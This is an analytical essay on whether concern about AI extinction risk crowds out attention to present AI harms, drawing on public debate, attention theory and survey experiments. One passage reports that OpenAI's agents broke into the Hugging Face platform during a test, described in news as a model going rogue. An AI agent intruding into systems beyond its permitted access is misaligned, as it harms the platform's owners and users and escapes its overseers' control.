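# Does concern about one AI problem crowd out another? Attention as a scarce resource in research communities

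## The dispute over distraction and the terms needed to follow it

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two fields. People in AI safety study what could go wrong with very capable systems, which might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), misused, or impossible to control. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in AI ethics study fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI. Much of their work concerns present harms, meaning those from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuses.

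Some critics of warnings about AI catastrophe argue that attention to possible catastrophe reduces attention or resources for the harms AI causes now (the distraction argument). Their opponents answer that different people and funders work on different problems, or that concern about one AI problem raises concern about the others. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle settle them, but people on both sides have mostly asserted them without offering any.

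### Two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety developed separately. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, to critical theory and to the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and, in its current form, to a community that formed around existential risk. In a well-known piece of ethics research, Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini documented racial bias in face-recognition systems. A safety researcher is more likely to ask how to specify human objectives precisely enough that a powerful system would pursue what people actually want.

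According to Bristow and colleagues, the root disagreement is arguably over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety work tends to aim at the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry most of the burdens. Someone with the safety researchers' beliefs and values will want to divide a research budget differently from someone with the ethics researchers', even if both have read the same papers.

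The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are a little misleading. Discrimination by a police system is a safety problem for the person it misidentifies, and the concern for future generations that motivates many safety researchers is a position in moral philosophy. Bristow and colleagues make both points, and they consider the picture of two hostile camps a caricature, since the two groups support many of the same policies and plenty of people fit neither. Olle Häggström's chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) also describes the terms as fuzzy and overlapping, with ethics roughly covering the incremental effects of present-day AI and safety the transformative consequences of future AI. This complicates any count of the papers or dollars devoted to each field, because the totals depend on where the counter draws the line.

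### The distraction argument in 2023

Tension between the fields is older than 2023, but two public statements that year brought it into the newspapers. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. More than 30,000 people signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

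Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal and a former AI researcher at Google, objected within days. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reported on a speech she gave in Berlin that June. He took her to be alleging an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and the scanning of private phones to threats that may never arrive. In an interview with the news site Context, she said researchers had documented the existing harms for years and had been "piling up the receipts".

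*Nature* took the same side in an editorial that June, urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that doomsday talk suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI already does to society. Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, said that month that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, made a more testable version of the argument, saying that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

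These critics had specific harms in mind. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American in August 2023, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects workers to wage theft. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in Noema that summer, extended the complaint to problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war. Unusually, it also offered a causal account of the distraction, based on the limits of human attention.

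Both critics of the AI industry and people inside it have made the distraction argument. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*, reported that Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere builds language models, called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. An AI company can have its own reasons for preferring a debate about small problems to one about large ones.

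Other writers argued that the companies had the opposite interest. Olson (2023), in *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'*, argued that leading AI firms gain from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from measures that could hurt their business. Her examples of such measures were the European Union's AI Act, which would have made OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material in ChatGPT's training data, and an advocacy group's request that the US Federal Trade Commission investigate the company.

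This is a claim about who benefits, which is separate from the claim about effects. Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it distracts legislators, and neither does the probability of catastrophe. Whittaker said in Berlin that there was no evidence of AI being on the brink of malevolent superintelligence. Even if she was right, it would still be an open question whether talk of superintelligence had taken any grants away from research on bias.

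### Its return in autumn 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and several chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition grew up after years of public warnings about extinction, so the warnings had evidently not prevented it. For her argument to hold, the opposition would have to weaken after September, or at least grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

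On the same day, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) named fraud, AI-generated sexual images of children, breach of copyright and political deepfakes as the dangers that need urgent legislation. Drawing on the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, Ball wrote that existential claims may work as a smokescreen whether or not anybody intends it, and he did not accuse Coxon of bad faith. He also described a subtler diversion, in which people pay attention to a real event but blame the wrong culprit. OpenAI's agents had broken into the data platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, and news reports described a model that had "gone rogue", but in Ball's view the story was a company with poor security. Three weeks later, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* put much of the blame on a public debate whose terms the AI industry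 had set for years.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is a recent proponent who grants much to the other side. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but complained that the focus on it leaves no room for anything else. He wants policies that steer employers towards AI that assists workers rather than replaces them, and he wants people to discuss AI's effects on schools and its possible uses in tutoring and medicine.

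The list of subjects said to be neglected has changed. In 2023 it was mainly bias, surveillance and the people who label training data. By 2026 it also included jobs, schools and data centres, and Mollick had added the benefits of AI. This makes the argument harder to test than it looks, because a study of research on algorithmic bias could support or refute Buolamwini's claim without testing Mollick's.

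### The reply

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, said in 2023 that the quarrel felt like geothermal engineers getting angry at carbon-capture scientists. He argued that people specialise and nobody has a duty to talk about everything. Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker professional, conceded the same year that attention is finite and that trade-offs exist. But she objected to people who treat public debate as purely zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one problem is an equal loss for others. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accepted the danger of catastrophe and argued for talking about present harms too.

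Krier's comparison shows that two kinds of work can coexist, but not that they do. Geothermal engineers and carbon-capture scientists may well apply to the same climate fund, in which case a grant to one group leaves less money for the other. The reply is stronger where funders differ. If a donor who gives money to prevent human extinction had never heard of that risk from AI, he might have paid for pandemic preparedness or kept the money. It takes a further argument to show that he would have paid for research on biased hiring software.

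A bolder reply is that the two problems are complements, meaning that attention to one raises attention to the other. A legislator who first hears about AI through a warning of extinction may go on to ask what AI is doing to her constituents. If that happens often enough, people who work on present harms benefit from the warnings they resent. In a more conciliatory chapter, Häggström attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings about a "joint but fixed pool of attention and resources" and proposes that both fields unite against people who want faster AI development.

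In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connelly answered *Nature* on different ground, calling its editorial a serious failure of judgement because the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong about existential risk. Their point is compatible with the distraction argument, since warnings of catastrophe may draw attention away from present harms and the danger may be large enough to justify it. How much displacement occurs is an empirical question, but how much is acceptable depends on the size of the risks, on which the two fields disagree most. Evidence about crowding out can therefore correct false claims in this dispute without settling it.

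### Four things that "attention" can mean

Gomez complained about "our time" and "the public's mind space" together, though researchers' time and public attention are different resources. Much of the dispute mixes four meanings of "attention" in this way.

Worry is how concerned people say they are about a threat when asked. The same person can report being very worried about both deepfakes and extinction, because the question doesn't require a choice between them. Public attention covers what people search for, read and talk about. It includes salience, which is how readily people name an issue as important when they must choose among many. Issues necessarily compete for public attention, because a poll asking for the single most important problem gets one answer per person and a front page has limited room.

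Researchers' time is scarce in another way. Someone who spends a year on how to control future systems cannot spend that year auditing present ones, but a field can recruit more people, so the total time available is not fixed for long. Funding is similar, because a foundation that has set its budget for the year must cut one grant to enlarge another, but over several years budgets grow and new donors arrive.

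A finding about one of these does not settle the others. Polls might show worry about every AI problem rising together while a large foundation moved its grants from one field to another. Or extinction might dominate the news for a month without affecting any research posts, because universities and funders had committed the money years before. Whittaker and Buolamwini care about what legislators do. Legislators respond to voters' worries, headlines, expert advice and the organisations that can afford to lobby them, so displacement in any of these could affect legislation, but it might not.

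### Crowding out, level and share

Crowding out occurs when a problem receives less than it would have if another problem had not gained attention. "Less" can refer to the problem's level, which is the absolute amount it receives in papers, dollars or people, or to its share, which is its fraction of the total. The two measures can give opposite answers.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 60 study present harms, 10 study catastrophe and 30 study other topics. Interest in catastrophe then grows, and the number who study it rises to 40. The effect on research into present harms depends on where the 30 newcomers came from.

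| Source of the 30 newcomers | Present harms | Catastrophe | Other topics | Total | Share of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the change) | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 60% |
| Present harms | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Other topics | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60% |
| Outside the field | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 | 46% |
| Outside the field, while 20 more outsiders join present harms | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 | 53% |

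If all 30 leave present harms, that group halves, as the distraction argument predicts. If they leave other topics, the field is still zero-sum because its total has not changed, but the present-harms group loses nobody. The people crowded out are those working on subjects that neither side of the dispute mentions. The distraction argument therefore requires both a fixed total and a loss that falls on present harms.

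When the newcomers arrive from outside, the level of present harms stays at 60, but its share drops from 60% to 46%. In the last row, the new interest in AI also brings 20 people to present harms, so the level grows by a third while the share falls from 60% to 53%, and a writer could accurately report either growth or decline. For most of the complaints of 2023, the level seems the better guide, because 80 people can investigate more wrongful arrests than 60 can, whatever their colleagues are doing. Share matters where the total cannot grow, as with an afternoon of parliamentary hearings, but the distinction makes little difference there because level and share rise and fall together.

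The level can mislead too, because crowding out is a comparison with a counterfactual, the level one problem would have had if the other had not gained attention. If L₀ is the counterfactual level and L₁ is the observed level, the amount of crowding out is L₀ − L₁. Zero means the two problems are independent, and a negative number means attention to one helped the other.

In the third case, 30 newcomers came from outside and present harms stayed at 60. If 10 of those 30 were students who would have gone into AI ethics had nobody told them about extinction, then L₀ is 70, L₁ is 60, and work on present harms has lost 10 researchers, a loss that no head count will show. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint from the ethics side, that the safety community has been better at recruiting college students.

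The error can also run in the other direction. In June 2023, while extinction was in the headlines, Olson wrote of a "crisis of funding and attention" in AI ethics. A reader who knew only those two facts might conclude that one caused the other, but Olson traced the crisis to the companies. Google had fired Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell after they wrote about the dangers of large language models, and Microsoft and Twitter had later dismantled their ethics teams. In her account, this happened because the more such researchers found, the more the companies' business models looked like part of the problem. If she is right, those jobs would have disappeared even without an open letter about extinction, so L₀ was already low and the fall in the level is little evidence for or against crowding out.

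Nobody can rerun 2023 without the open letters, so L₀ always has to be estimated indirectly. An experimenter can show a warning to randomly chosen people and withhold it from others. Someone working from records can project a field's earlier growth forward, but this fails if growth was about to slow anyway. They can also compare the field with a neighbouring one that the new concern did not reach, unless other problems affected that field.

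## Arguments for and against a fixed supply of attention

Nobody can observe how much attention other problems would have received without the warnings, so people fall back on general views about how attention works. If the supply of attention is fixed, the warnings must have drawn some away from another problem, but if it can grow, they may not have. Social scientists and philosophers were arguing about this long before AI became a public issue, and they did not all mean the same quantity by "attention".

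### Readers, arenas and agendas

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known argument for scarcity. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Just as a place overrun by rabbits runs short of lettuce, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

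Each person can take in only a fixed amount, but new researchers read papers as well as write them, so a field's total attention grows as people join it. Suppose a field has N researchers, each of whom writes w papers a year and reads r. Together they produce Nw papers and read papers Nr times, so the average paper has r/w readers whatever the size of the field. But the fraction of the year's papers that any one person can read, r/(Nw), falls as the field grows. If everyone writes 2 papers and reads 100, the average paper has 50 readers in a field of 100 people and also in a field of 1,000, but each researcher reads half of the papers in the smaller field and only a twentieth of those in the larger one.

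The scarcity of attention that Simon described is most severe for readers whose number does not grow with the field, such as ministers, legislators and the few people who decide what a foundation will fund. His remedy was to filter information before it reached them. Little (2025), in *Information and Attention*, recalls Simon's rule that a new unit in an organisation saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An advisory office that reads a thousand papers on AI and sends a minister ten pages meets that condition, but its staff still have to decide how to divide those pages between biased software and human extinction.

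Institutions also have limited room for problems. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, described public life as a set of arenas in which people promote problems and compete for space. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", such as the columns of a newspaper or the airtime of a news programme, and a problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. They counted the research community and private foundations among the arenas, along with legislatures, courts and the news. The arenas also affect one another. A problem that is prominent in the news is more likely to get a hearing in parliament, which then leads to more news coverage.

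Only a few problems reach "celebrity status". According to the summary that Hudson reproduces in *Celebrity status*, more hold some public attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep working on them, and most stay at the margins. AI ethics seems to belong to the middle group, since it has its own conferences and journals, which can continue while newspapers cover other topics.

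Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguished competition between problems from competition between rival descriptions of one problem. When the risk of extinction from AI is in the news, AI may take space from crime or housing, while extinction takes space from bias within coverage of AI. Bias then has a smaller share of a larger space and could gain or lose overall, like the present-harms group in the hypothetical field of 100 researchers.

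These capacities may not be fixed. A newspaper has one front page, but a conference can accept more papers when more people submit them. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which applied the model to blogs, found that they had more capacity than older arenas. Even a newspaper may have room for another social problem. *Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles on homelessness, challenged the zero-sum claim because not all news coverage discusses social problems. If so, a new problem can take space from other news instead of from other social problems.

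In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu made the stronger claim that the public agenda is zero-sum, so a new issue can enter it only at the expense of others. A network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories and the front page of the New York Times for about eight. But he thought the most basic limit was in the audience. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named only four or five.

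He put the idea into an equation, which for a single rival issue is

ΔP = b·M·Q − c·N·P

Here P is the percentage of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in P. Q is the percentage that names the rival issue. M is the amount of recent news about the issue, N is the amount about the rival, and b and c measure how strongly news shifts people's answers. The first term represents people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the second represents people who switch the other way.

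Zhu tested this on the three issues that led American polls between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He compared 16 national polls with 48 weeks of coverage in the New York Times and on three television networks. As he expected, the deficit and the Gulf took concern from each other. News about the deficit drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, while news about the war had the opposite effect after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again when fighting became imminent.

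By contrast, news about the deficit or the war raised concern about the recession. Zhu suggested that this was because reporters covering those stories speculated about damage to the economy. He counted four of his six relationships as competitive and concluded that zero-sum was the rule, with exceptions. However, two of those four were not statistically significant, while the two relationships in which news about one issue raised concern about another were both significant. His results therefore show clear competition only between the deficit and the war, with the recession gaining from both. He also acknowledged that the three issues made up only about 40% of the answers, though his model let people move only among them.

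Later work with far more data supports his general view. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) studied the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020, and Peng (2023) described the result as an "essentially competitive" system whose balance had not changed over time. Still, the recession may be a better guide to AI than the average issue is. Two problems with the same technology have more in common than a war and a budget deficit, and a reporter covering one has an obvious reason to mention the other.

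None of this applies easily to a research field, because a field can recruit new researchers. Budgets are closer to the fixed supply Zhu had in mind, at least within a single year, and he thought they were the best measure of what policymakers care about.

### Why researchers spread out

Séb Krier replied to the critics that people specialise. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gave a more exact version of this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he asked how a scientific community should divide its members between two approaches to the same problem. An approach is more likely to succeed with more people working on it, but beyond some point each extra person adds less than the one before. If everyone joins the more promising approach, the last few to join add almost nothing, and the community would do better if they tried the other one.

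Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose 20 researchers want to find the structure of a molecule. There is a 60% chance that approach A is the right one and a 40% chance that approach B is. If an approach is right, n people working on it will find the answer with probability n/(n + 5). With n people on A and the rest on B, the community's chance of success is

0.6 × n/(n + 5) + 0.4 × (20 − n)/(25 − n)

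This comes to 48% if all 20 work on A, and reaches its maximum of 67% if 12 work on A and 8 on B.

If all 20 researchers only wanted to back the approach more likely to work, they would all choose A. Kitcher's explanation for why eight would choose the other one is that researchers also want credit. Scientists honour whoever gets the answer first, so an ambitious researcher cares about the chance of being that person, which is roughly the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

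| People on A | People on B | Community's chance of success | Each person's chance of credit on A | Each person's chance of credit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 48.0% | 2.4% | 6.7% (for the first to switch) |
| 13 | 7 | 66.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 8 | 67.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

The first person to leave approach A nearly triples her chance of credit. Others follow until both approaches offer the same odds, with 13 people on one and 7 on the other. This split is almost the best possible for the community, though nobody had to plan it or care about the common good.

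Michael Strevens developed the point in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which defends the convention that the first discoverer gets all the credit and the runner-up gets none. The rule sends more people to the more promising approach than rewarding everyone who reaches the goal would. Strevens argued that this suits science because a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society.

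Kitcher's model is zero-sum, which people who cite specialisation against the distraction argument tend to miss. There are always 20 researchers, and anyone who joins A has left B. But the model also limits crowding out, because the more people leave B, the better the prospects of those who stay. If talk of extinction drew people out of research on fairness, it would become easier to win credit for answering the open questions there, and some people would come back.

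The incentive to leave a crowded approach, A, for a neglected one, B, can fail. If one foundation pays all 20 researchers and backs only the approach it considers most promising, all 20 work on A, however much credit they could earn on B. Herding has a similar effect, because researchers who judge an approach by how many able people have joined it find A more attractive as it becomes more crowded. The incentive also fails if the first person on B can do nothing without a laboratory and colleagues, because then nobody wants to go first.

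Kitcher's model also does not fully fit the dispute over AI, because A and B are two routes to one discovery, whereas researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly look for different things. Credit can still draw people to either field, since each has its own referees and conferences. But the two fields do not share a single chance of success that a division of researchers could maximise, and their researchers would disagree about the best division.

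### When people copy each other's focus

In their Noema essay, the neuroscientist and computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argue, in effect, that herding leads concern about one AI risk to crowd out others. They start from limits like Zhu's: governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can consider only so many risks. These limits alone would not crowd anything out, because a thousand people with limited attention could still look at a thousand different things. But Richards and his co-authors add that people take cues from each other about where to direct their attention, which produces a collective focus. If prominent scientists centre that focus on extinction, other risks could lose many researchers and regulators at once.

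The authors compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike. Asteroids have struck before, yet societies spend little on deflecting them, because a major effort would divert resources from more likely problems such as climate change. The authors object to ranking AI extinction as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't ask for research on it to stop.

Part of their argument is that rules designed to address one AI problem can hinder work on another, which would hold even if attention were unlimited. For example, limits on the open release of AI models make sense against a system that might escape human control, but they could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

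They also claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry, since an hour spent on either problem is lost to the other. The asymmetry seems to come from their prior view that fixing today's systems also closes off the most likely paths to catastrophe. Some people who fear extinction claim the opposite asymmetry, also based on a prior view of where the danger lies. They say that halting AI development would prevent many everyday harms too, while making software less biased would do nothing to prevent extinction.

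Copying could also draw attention to the problems that the authors care about. If students and journalists copy each other's interest in AI generally, they take up a subject that includes bias and surveillance, but if they copy an interest in extinction specifically, they may never look at either. The essay contains no evidence on which happens.

### The distraction argument as premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to make the distraction argument precise enough to test. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

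- a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- b) technology executives dominate policy discussions and push for self-regulation;
- c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

A further premise states that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Tobacco and energy executives have long dominated policy discussions about their industries, and they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands.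 In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini system unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Legislators have continued to pass laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the last premise too, because attention and resources are "not always zero-sum". But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data is a priority on one view of AI risk and ineffective on another, so a company persuaded of the second view might stop doing it.

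They conclude that the claims in the distraction argument are largely unsupported. This seems fair as a verdict on the four effects, but their reconstruction makes the argument harder to defend than it needs to be. The last premise requires all four effects together, when any one of them might be enough. The reconstruction also omits the most direct route, described in the Noema account, in which people have less time for present harms. This requires neither hype nor scheming by executives. Much of the evidence against distraction concerns levels of attention, such as steady or growing interest in AI ethics, and doesn't show whether those levels would have been higher without the competing concern. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from outside the dispute.

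### Whether one concern overrides another

Even if attention could grow, a funder might decide that one problem matters so much more than the others that the others should get nothing. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems. They grant that current work on accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops being true under longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

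The arithmetic behind their worry is simple. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average, and a good health programme might do as well. If we also count ten trillion people who might live in the future, it saves about 10 million, and almost nothing that helps only people alive today can match that. This is why they write that "one framework is designed to override the other".

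Loi and colleagues object to the calculation itself. Its probabilities are experts' opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies of a coin toss, and it cannot include rights and dignity. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short causal chains, because these are easier to model. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to coordinate against a global threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it much less attention, though they admit that establishing such a bias would require empirical research. AlgorithmWatch would rather put the effort into assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, testing safeguards against election misinformation, and investigating data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

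The objection is strong against someone who accepts the calculation and controls money that would otherwise go to present harms. It is weaker against a longtermist donor who would never have funded work on present harms, unless he changes the minds of people who would have. Loi and colleagues think this is happening, citing grants to AI safety and the placement of a fellow in a US senator's office.

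Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks we should usually assume that claims of distraction are false. He argues that when people learn of a new reason to fear AI, they don't normally become less afraid of the dangers they already knew about, and may become more afraid. He was commenting on an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi that found no loss of concern about immediate harms. His point is a good one about worry, but worry has the least obvious limit of any kind of attention.

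He makes exceptions for scarcer resources. Anyone with limited money for reducing harm has to choose between problems. In politics, opponents who hear five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the other four, which gives advocates a reason to mention fewer. Remedies can also conflict. He thinks this happens mostly between catastrophic risks, since measures against a dangerous concentration of power can make it harder to deal with misaligned systems, and vice versa. He sees little conflict between extinction and everyday harms, because measures against one mostly help with the other or leave it unaffected.

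Mowshowitz believes that campaigns about AI ethics have hurt efforts to address extinction risk, rather than the reverse. He says they made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the US administration that officials became slow to listen to warnings about extinction. If he is right, one concern hurt another through its reputation, which could happen even if attention were plentiful.

### What the name "AI safety" covers

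Another argument concerns reputation rather than hours or money. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare two definitions of the field. On the broad one, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They found that many researchers and organisations state something like the broad definition but act as though the narrow one were true.

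The boundary of a field affects what its members read, whom they work with, which results they take seriously and whom outsiders regard as experts. Under the narrow definition, a project on privacy loses priority before anyone has weighed its merits, and politicians who want advice on AI safety don't invite privacy specialists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how the boundary can keep out particular papers. If two teams run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one claims that the results will carry over to more powerful systems, only that team's work counts as AI safety, although the experimental contribution is the same. Researchers who add such a claim will tend to be those who had already accepted the narrow definition.

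They also think the narrow boundary makes for poor explanations. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Assigning the first to ethics and the second to safety hides the shared cause. So they want both kinds of research at the same conferences and want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

A broad definition of AI safety might cause neglect of catastrophic risks. Some of its proponents answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduces harm more than other work does. But they suspect it does not, which means they expect their definition to move resources away from it. A funder of AI safety who adopted the definition would have more applicants for the same money, and some of the researchers who now get grants would lose them.

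The paper's evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which show how people use the words but not that anyone missed a publication or a seat on a panel as a result. Any harm probably varies with the setting. A fairness researcher whose field has its own conferences and journals can do without the word "safety" for years, but the label may start to matter when a government is hiring for a new AI safety institute.

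### The quarrel over ocean plastic

Marine scientists had a similar argument in 2019, with the roles reversed. In *Ocean plastic pollution: A convenient but distracting truth?*, Richard Stafford and Peter Jones argued that plastic, the visible and popular problem, was distracting people from the larger problems of climate change and overfishing. They thought plastic had become a popular cause partly because its remedies were easy. People could buy reusable bottles, and inventors could promise clean-up machines and biodegradable substitutes. None of these remedies addressed the over-consumption that, in their view, lay behind all three problems.

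Their mechanism doesn't need a fixed supply of attention. Someone who has given up plastic bottles may feel that she has done her part for the sea and ignore fishing, even if she has plenty of time to worry about it. Similarly, an AI company might pay for research on distant catastrophes and then feel, or hope its customers will feel, that it has done enough to be responsible. AlgorithmWatch suspects AI companies of something similar.

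Stephanie Avery-Gomm and colleagues replied in *There is nothing convenient about plastic pollution*, rejecting the premise that environmental problems have to compete. They held that societies can act on plastic, climate change and species loss together. Stafford and Jones responded that nobody should separate the issues, but that the current approach to plastic could still distract from meaningful action. By then the disagreement had narrowed a good deal, from whether concern about plastic is a distraction to whether the focus on bottles and clean-up machines is.

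Stafford and Jones argued mainly from the relative severity of the threats and the shallowness of the popular remedies. Those points could show that plastic got more attention than it deserved, but not that the attention was taken from fishing or climate change. Avery-Gomm and colleagues argued that the problems are connected and that people can address several at once, but that doesn't show that people do. Neither side had tracked whether people who bought reusable bottles went on to eat less fish or take fewer flights.

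## Experiments that expose people to one threat and measure concern about another

An experiment can test part of what the plastic dispute left open. If researchers randomly choose who reads a warning about one threat, the concern that the other participants express about a second threat estimates L₀, the counterfactual level. Researchers have run such experiments on AI, COVID-19 and a proposed technology for cooling the planet.

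### Headlines about extinction

The main experiments on AI come from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three tests of the distraction argument, run in 2024 on 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans.

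Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. Another read five about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

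Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked them how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two judgements, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

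The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
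|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
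| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently paid attention to them. If concern were zero-sum, the ratings of present harms should have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were positive, although only the one from the first study was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in the second study, which is larger than any of the increases but not quite significant at the 5% level after correction. The third study asked the same question and found a small rise. The 95% confidence interval implied by its P value runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42 but not a smaller one. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement in a category,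 while the second used one statement picked at random. But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the headlines affected British readers differently. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its results section, which describes the effects on present harms as mixed and reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

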